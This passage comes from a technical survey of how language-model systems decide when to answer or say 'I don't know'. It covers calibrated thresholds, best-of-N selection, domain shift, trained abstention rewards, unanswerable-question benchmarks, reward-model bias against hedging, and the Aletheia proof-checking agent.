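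This procedure gave higher coverage than the original for all 21 combinations. At three quarters of the base error, it issued certificates in 28% of draws instead of 10%, and average coverage rose from 5% to 16%. It does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong, but issuing them more often lowers the worst case, δ/P. The same simulation gives a rough forecast of P, so a developer can check whether a certificate is likely before paying for labels.

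### Calibrating on best-of-N winners

So far, each calibration answer has been a single sample. The winner of best-of-N is not exchangeable with single samples, because the system picked it for its high score, and that score tends to overstate its quality. A certificate calibrated on single samples therefore gives no guarantee for best-of-N winners.

Balaji measured the effect with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B on new GSM8K problems. The procedure certified a threshold on single solutions, and the system then applied that threshold to the highest-scoring of up to 32 solutions. Four combinations of model and score produced certificates often enough to analyze. The middle columns show selective error as a multiple of the target, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

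| Model and score | Single answers | Best of 32 | Coverage when calibrated on winners, N = 1 | Coverage when calibrated on winners, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 | 2.6% | under 0.1% |

In three of the four cases, selective error met the target for single answers but rose to 1.12 to 1.52 times the target for winners. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, the actual error rate was about 15% against a target of 10%. These figures come from the 3% to 14% of draws that produced a certificate, so their exact size is uncertain. Test error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all draws because most draws certified nothing, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

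The correction is to run best-of-32 on every calibration question and label only the winner. Calibration and use then follow the same procedure, so the guarantee holds again. This needs no more labels than before, but it needs 32 times as many generated answers. The developer also has to repeat the calibration after changing N, the language model or the reward model.

The larger drawback is low coverage. In the three cases where selection had raised the error, average coverage at N = 32 was 0.5% or less, so the system almost always said "I don't know". The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the only score in the table for which choosing among more candidates kept improving accuracy. Selecting with this probe reduced the winners' base error to 12%, below the 16% target, so the system would have met the target even if it had answered every question.

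These results come from calibration sets of only 74 and 122 problems, so they partly repeat the earlier finding that small sets rarely certify anything. A larger set would probably recover some coverage, but it would not help much if the score no longer separates good winners from bad ones.

### Thresholds under a change of task

A certificate also fails when the questions change. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another set, such as trivia or questions about news articles. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other sets. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions.

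The difficulty came from mixing different kinds of questions. When all the test questions were of one kind, the model's own probabilities ranked its answers about as well as a scorer trained to rank them. Reward scores cause the same difficulty when their offset differs between kinds of questions.

Kamath and colleagues trained a small scorer on the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer, using examples from SQuAD and from a third dataset that did not appear in the test. At 80% accuracy on the questions it answered, the system could answer 56% of all questions, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities and 75% with a perfect scorer. Training the scorer on SQuAD alone gave 54%, so most of the gain came from using a trained scorer and the rest from adding the third dataset. They compared scorers across the whole coverage–error curve, but did not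 guarantee an error rate on the new questions at any chosen threshold.

Balaji took thresholds certified on GSM8K, with each model's base error there as the target error rate, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. This gave 72 combinations of model, task and score. In 45 of them, the model's base error on the new task was above the target, and the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 40 of those 45. In the other 27, the base error was already at or below the target, and the error rate among released answers never exceeded it.

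The threshold contributed little to either result. In the median case, the error among released answers was 94% of the new task's base error, so answering every question would have given almost the same error rate. With OLMo-3-7B, a threshold set for a 34% error target on GSM8K released answers to the logic puzzles that were wrong 57% to 62% of the time, where the model's base error was 63%. Restoring the guarantee would require labelled questions from the new task, and the score separates right from wrong answers so poorly there that recalibrating would probably yield no certificate.

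## Other ways for a system to say "I don't know"

If a score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, no threshold on it will help. The system can instead decide whether to answer based on how probable the answer's text is, how many candidates agree, or the language model's own judgement of its answer. Developers can also train the language model to write "I don't know" itself.

Popular misconceptions are a hard case for all of these methods. For example, goldfish can remember things for months, but many people believe they remember for only three seconds. Suppose a system is asked "How long does a goldfish remember things?" and 13 of its 16 candidate answers are "three seconds", two are "months" and one is "five minutes".

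| Method | What it measures | Extra work for 16 candidates | Likely result for "three seconds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | How much raters would like the answer | 16 reward-model scores | Passes if raters share the belief |
| Likelihood | How typical the text is for the language model | Almost none | Passes |
| Agreement | How consistently the model gives one answer | Comparing the answers' meanings | Passes, with 13 of 16 votes |
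| Self-assessment | Whether the model judges the answer to be true | 16 short checks by the language model | Passes if the model "believes" the myth |
| Trained abstention | What the model learned from earlier rewards | None, but a training run beforehand | Depends on the training questions |

A verifier trained on correctness labels is more likely to reject the goldfish myth, but only if what it learned from those labels applies to questions about goldfish.

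### Likelihood and longer reasoning

Likelihood takes little extra compute because the language model already computes token probabilities. But a claim that appears often in the training data tends to get a high probability even if it is false.

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested likelihood under favorable conditions. They gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Every answer was a three-digit number, so length differences could not distort the score. Each model reasoned for a fixed number of tokens, from 500 to 8,000, and the software added the word "Wait" if the model was about to stop early. The system then showed the answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

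With the threshold at 0, longer reasoning raised accuracy. At 0.95, the models answered few problems after short reasoning but got almost all of those right. Longer reasoning then produced more answers, sometimes with lower accuracy. This resembles extra draws in best-of-N, where the later answers come mostly from harder questions.

The threshold also affected how the two models compared. R1 and s1 were about equally accurate when they had to answer everything. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores, and R1 scored well above s1 at longer reasoning lengths. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for that penalty would be 0.5, and Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 0.95 is optimal. The test had only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

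Reasoning for even longer may not help. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave the same models 60 AIME problems and up to 16,000 tokens. R1's accuracy peaked at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and then fell to 54.9%, which they attribute to the model abandoning correct answers. But their figures are inconsistent. By their count of changed answers, R1 had a net loss of 18 correct answers between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, yet its reported accuracy rose by a percentage point over that range. The exact turning point is therefore doubtful.

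### Agreement among samples

Best-of-N already produces the candidates needed to measure agreement. The simplest measure is the share that give the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* first groups candidates that mean the same thing, so that "three seconds" and "about 3 s" count as one answer. If group k contains a share pₖ of the candidates, the entropy is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy is zero when all candidates agree and grows as their answers diverge. Sixteen different numbers for the church tower's steps would give an entropy of 2.77. The goldfish pool, with shares of 13/16, 2/16 and 1/16, gives 0.60. A system that abstained above 1.0 would correctly decline to answer the church tower question but would falsely tell the user that goldfish forget everything in three seconds.

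Terven and colleagues note that semantic entropy targets arbitrary made-up answers, and that consistent mistakes can escape any check based on agreement. Requiring agreement can also do harm when only a minority of the candidates are correct. If a reward model ranked one of the two "months" candidates first, a rule requiring the winner to have majority support would block it.

A simple program can compare numerical answers, but deciding whether two explanations mean the same thing usually takes another language model, which adds computation and can make mistakes.

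### Self-assessment against a trained selector

In self-assessment, the language model judges a proposed answer, as in the self-verification score described earlier. Checking an answer uses the model's knowledge differently from writing one, so it can catch some slips. It is less likely to catch an error when the same false information affects both the answer and the check.

Terven and colleagues compared this score with a trained scorer, which they call a selector, and with reinforcement learning. For the two scorers, Qwen3-14B wrote one answer per test question at zero temperature. They tested on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, with t set to 0.65 and 0.85. A correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t points, and "I don't know" earned nothing. The results below are averaged over both values of t, with points given per 100 questions.

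| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Selective error | Points | NQ-Open coverage | Selective error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement-learning recipe | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated self-assessment | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
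| Always abstaining | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector improved on self-assessment in two ways that the averages don't show. At t = 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for self-assessment. At t = 0.85, self-assessment released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% and got 11% of those wrong.

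The selector learned from 8,000 labelled answers, while the self-assessment baseline used only 500 for calibration. To check whether the extra labels explained the selector's gain, Terven and colleagues also calibrated the baseline on the same 8,000 answers, but its result hardly changed. The gain therefore came from learning to judge the question and answer.

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than telling it the threshold alone did. But raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best recipe's coverage by only about two points, compared with 20 for the selector. One possible reason is that training compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher t lowers every reward equally and the change cancels out, so the model learns to adjust to the threshold only when the responses include both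 answers and abstentions.

Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, and a selector took 38 minutes. But the comparison does not show that selection is always better, because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs used 504.

On NQ-Open, where the calibration from TriviaQA no longer held, the selector still ranked answers better than self-assessment did. It scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for self-assessment. After the partial manual review mentioned earlier, the selector's result was −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.6, so it may have done about as well as never answering.

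#### What a test with one candidate can show

Every scorer received the same single answer to each question, so the scorers could differ only in which answers they chose to show or withhold. The TriviaQA result is therefore direct evidence that a trained selector can compare answers to different questions better than self-assessment can. A global threshold depends on this comparison because it applies the same cutoff to every question.

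The test did not cover choosing among several answers to one question. In Landesberg's experiment, described earlier, GPT-5's scores were much worse at that than at the task the test did cover. The test also does not show whether the selector's probabilities would hold for the highest of N scores, where most of Balaji's single-answer thresholds failed.

It also loses best-of-N's chance to find a correct answer among several samples. For the goldfish question, the single answer would probably be "three seconds", so the system could at best say "I don't know". A pool of 16 contains two correct answers that a good scorer could find.

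### Training the language model to abstain

R-Tuning, an early approach, uses examples to train a language model to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, the question is labelled with "I don't know" as the correct response. The goldfish question would not get this label, because some of the model's answers are right.

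TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained models with only two rewards, which gave abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers. These models almost never abstained, because a guess could never score lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in benchmarks.

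The table below shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a search tool, averaged over four sets of questions. Wei and colleagues report wrong answers as a share of all questions. The last two columns give their figures converted to coverage and selective error.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85% | 62% |
| Two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
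| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 40% |

TruthRL eliminated more than half of the wrong answers and lost only about one correct answer per 100 questions, but two in five of its answers were still wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, two thirds of its answers were wrong, so the model would have scored higher under these rewards by always abstaining.

#### What the reward for abstaining determines

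TruthRL's rewards match the earlier penalty rule with c = 1. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that TruthRL therefore has a built-in threshold of 0.5. With a reward of a for abstaining, the threshold becomes

t = (1 + a) / 2.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats a as adjustable. For example, a = 0.6 gives t = 0.8.

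Pan and colleagues instead vary the incentive to abstain by question. Suppose the model responds to the goldfish question eight times during training, with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5. TruthRL subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives training signals of about 2.1 for the correct answer, 0.7 for the abstentions and −0.7 for the wrong answers. TIAR then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the signal for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the responses that weren't abstentions. Here p̂ is 1/6, so the signal for abstaining rises from 0.7 to about 1.4.

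This strengthens the push toward abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones, but the push still changes direction at p̂ = 0.5. A developer who needs a stricter threshold has to change the rewards.

The measured benefit is also small. The adjusted model had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, about as many as chance alone would produce. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so random variation between runs could explain the difference.

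#### Learning when to abstain, or only how often

A correctly designed reward does not guarantee that a model abstains on the right questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and an adjustable penalty for mistakes. When the penalty was below a critical value, the model still answered almost everything, abstaining on 1% to 3% of new problems, compared with 2% before training.

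At four times the critical penalty, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model was more than 90% likely to be right. The model's accuracy when answering reached 77% and 80% in two runs, and it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. With a penalty just above the critical level, the model abstained more selectively, on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts and on 1% of the others.

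Misconceptions may be especially hard to cover this way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that have little basis in what a model knows from false answers that draw on real associations with the subject. Models learned to decline questions that led to the first kind, but in two training setups they declined only 28% and 33% of the questions that led to the second. The goldfish myth probably belongs to the second kind. Training on the goldfish question could correct that answer without making the model more careful about other myths.

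Trained abstention also makes mistakes harder to inspect. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) notes that evaluators cannot tell how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. A system that uses a threshold still generates the answer it withholds, so someone can label it correct or incorrect.

### Questions that have no answer

So far, every question has had a correct answer that the model might not know, but users also ask questions that nobody can answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have unknown answers, false premises or missing information, while others are subjective, unclear or about events after the model's training.

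AbstentionBench tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters, abstain when a question can't be answered. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than their ordinary counterparts, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally made models worse at abstaining.

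This seems to conflict with what Jurayj and colleagues found because the two tests measure different things. They used AIME problems, which all have answers, and applied a separate threshold to decide whether to show the model's answer. On AbstentionBench, the model itself had to stop and say that something was wrong. Longer reasoning can make correct answers more likely without helping a model judge when to stop.

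The models tested in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer tests suggest that later models have the same weakness. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, and they almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. In 2026, Pan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with three much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2. On AbstentionBench questions with unknown answers, the small model made the best decisions about when to abstain.

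For the prednisone question, asking "How much does your dog weigh?" is more useful than a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. A system that uses a score threshold can give such an explanation only if one of the candidates contains it.

### "I don't know" as a candidate

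A language model trained to abstain will sometimes write "I don't know" as one of its N candidates. The system can also add this reply to every pool. The reward model then scores it with the rest, and the system shows whichever reply scores highest. It answers only if

r(x, y*) ≥ r(x, "I don't know"),

where y* is the best real answer. The threshold τ has become the score of "I don't know" for question x, so it changes from one question to the next.

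This could solve the offset problem. The best answer to question B, from earlier, scored −0.5, or 1.5 with an offset of 2, so a fixed threshold of 0 rejected it without the offset and accepted it with the offset. If "I don't know" scores −0.7, the offset raises that score to 1.3. The answer then scores 0.2 higher than "I don't know" in both cases, so the system gives the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference also predicts how often raters would prefer the answer to "I don't know".

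This works only if the training comparisons include "I don't know". Otherwise, training doesn't calibrate its score against the answers' scores. Increasing N is also as risky as it is with a fixed threshold.

The available evidence suggests that ordinary reward models would set this threshold too low. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human preference data showed a similar bias against hedging.

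Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A direct "three seconds" would therefore have an advantage over a careful "I'm not sure, but probably months".

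Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' bias against hedging without retraining them. They measured how a model's internal representation differed between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and removed that component before computing the score. The models then gave higher scores to hedged versions when they had ranked the answers wrongly, and to direct versions when they had ranked them correctly. So the reward models contained useful information about their own uncertainty, which the bias had hidden.

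Both studies used replies that still name an answer. A bare "I don't know" offers the user less and could score even lower, so a developer would have to measure its score before relying on it. Rho and Lee avoid this problem because their option to reject every answer is not text, so the reward model doesn't have to score an admission of ignorance.

### Aletheia, an agent that checks the argument

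A mathematical proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so a checker can look for a faulty step instead of estimating the proof's overall quality. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia uses this kind of check to decide whether to submit a solution. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's three parts, all built on the language model Gemini: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that checks it, and a reviser that corrects it.

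*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent whose verifier can reach three verdicts. If the verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia submits it. If it finds minor faults, the solution goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts over. If the verifier has approved nothing within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it found no solution.

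This resembles the draw-until-pass rule, but with a written critique instead of a score. The reviser can learn from the critique what to fix, which isn't possible from a score alone. But the verdict has no threshold that an operator can raise or lower.

Keeping the verifier separate matters because the model noticed flaws that it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Their results show how much the difficulty of the problems affects reliability:

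| Problems | Solutions submitted | Correct among those graded |
|---|---|---|
| 30 at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 29 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| 700 problems by Paul Erdős listed as open | 212 | 31.5% |

An earlier version of Aletheia attempted the Erdős problems and declined to answer 70% of the time. Even so, 137 of the 200 solutions that experts could grade were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only under an unintended reading of the problem, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 solved what Erdős had asked.

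The accuracy formula for draw-until-pass explains how a fairly strict verifier can let through so many bad proofs. If the generator is right 1% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, only about 15% of the submitted proofs will be correct.

A later test used FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent. Both submitted solutions to the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time. Another Gemini model had also removed one proof as wrong in a final check.

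Most of the experts consulted judged that at least one of the two solutions was correct for each of the six problems, though they disagreed about one problem. But this result counts the better solution, which people picked after seeing both. Separately, one version got four of its six right and the other got five, so their selective error was 33% and 17%. The researchers say they deliberately gave up some problem-solving ability for reliability because few experts have time to check proofs.

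Other proof checkers illustrate the risks of accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones. In *QED* (2026), a verifier built on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. If the proofs are independent, the Clopper–Pearson bound still allows a selective error of up to about 13% at 90% confidence. The 17 acceptances don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the checking agent failed in three runs to validate a correct FirstProof solution by Aletheia, partly because the proof relied on a convention that mathematicians would take for granted.
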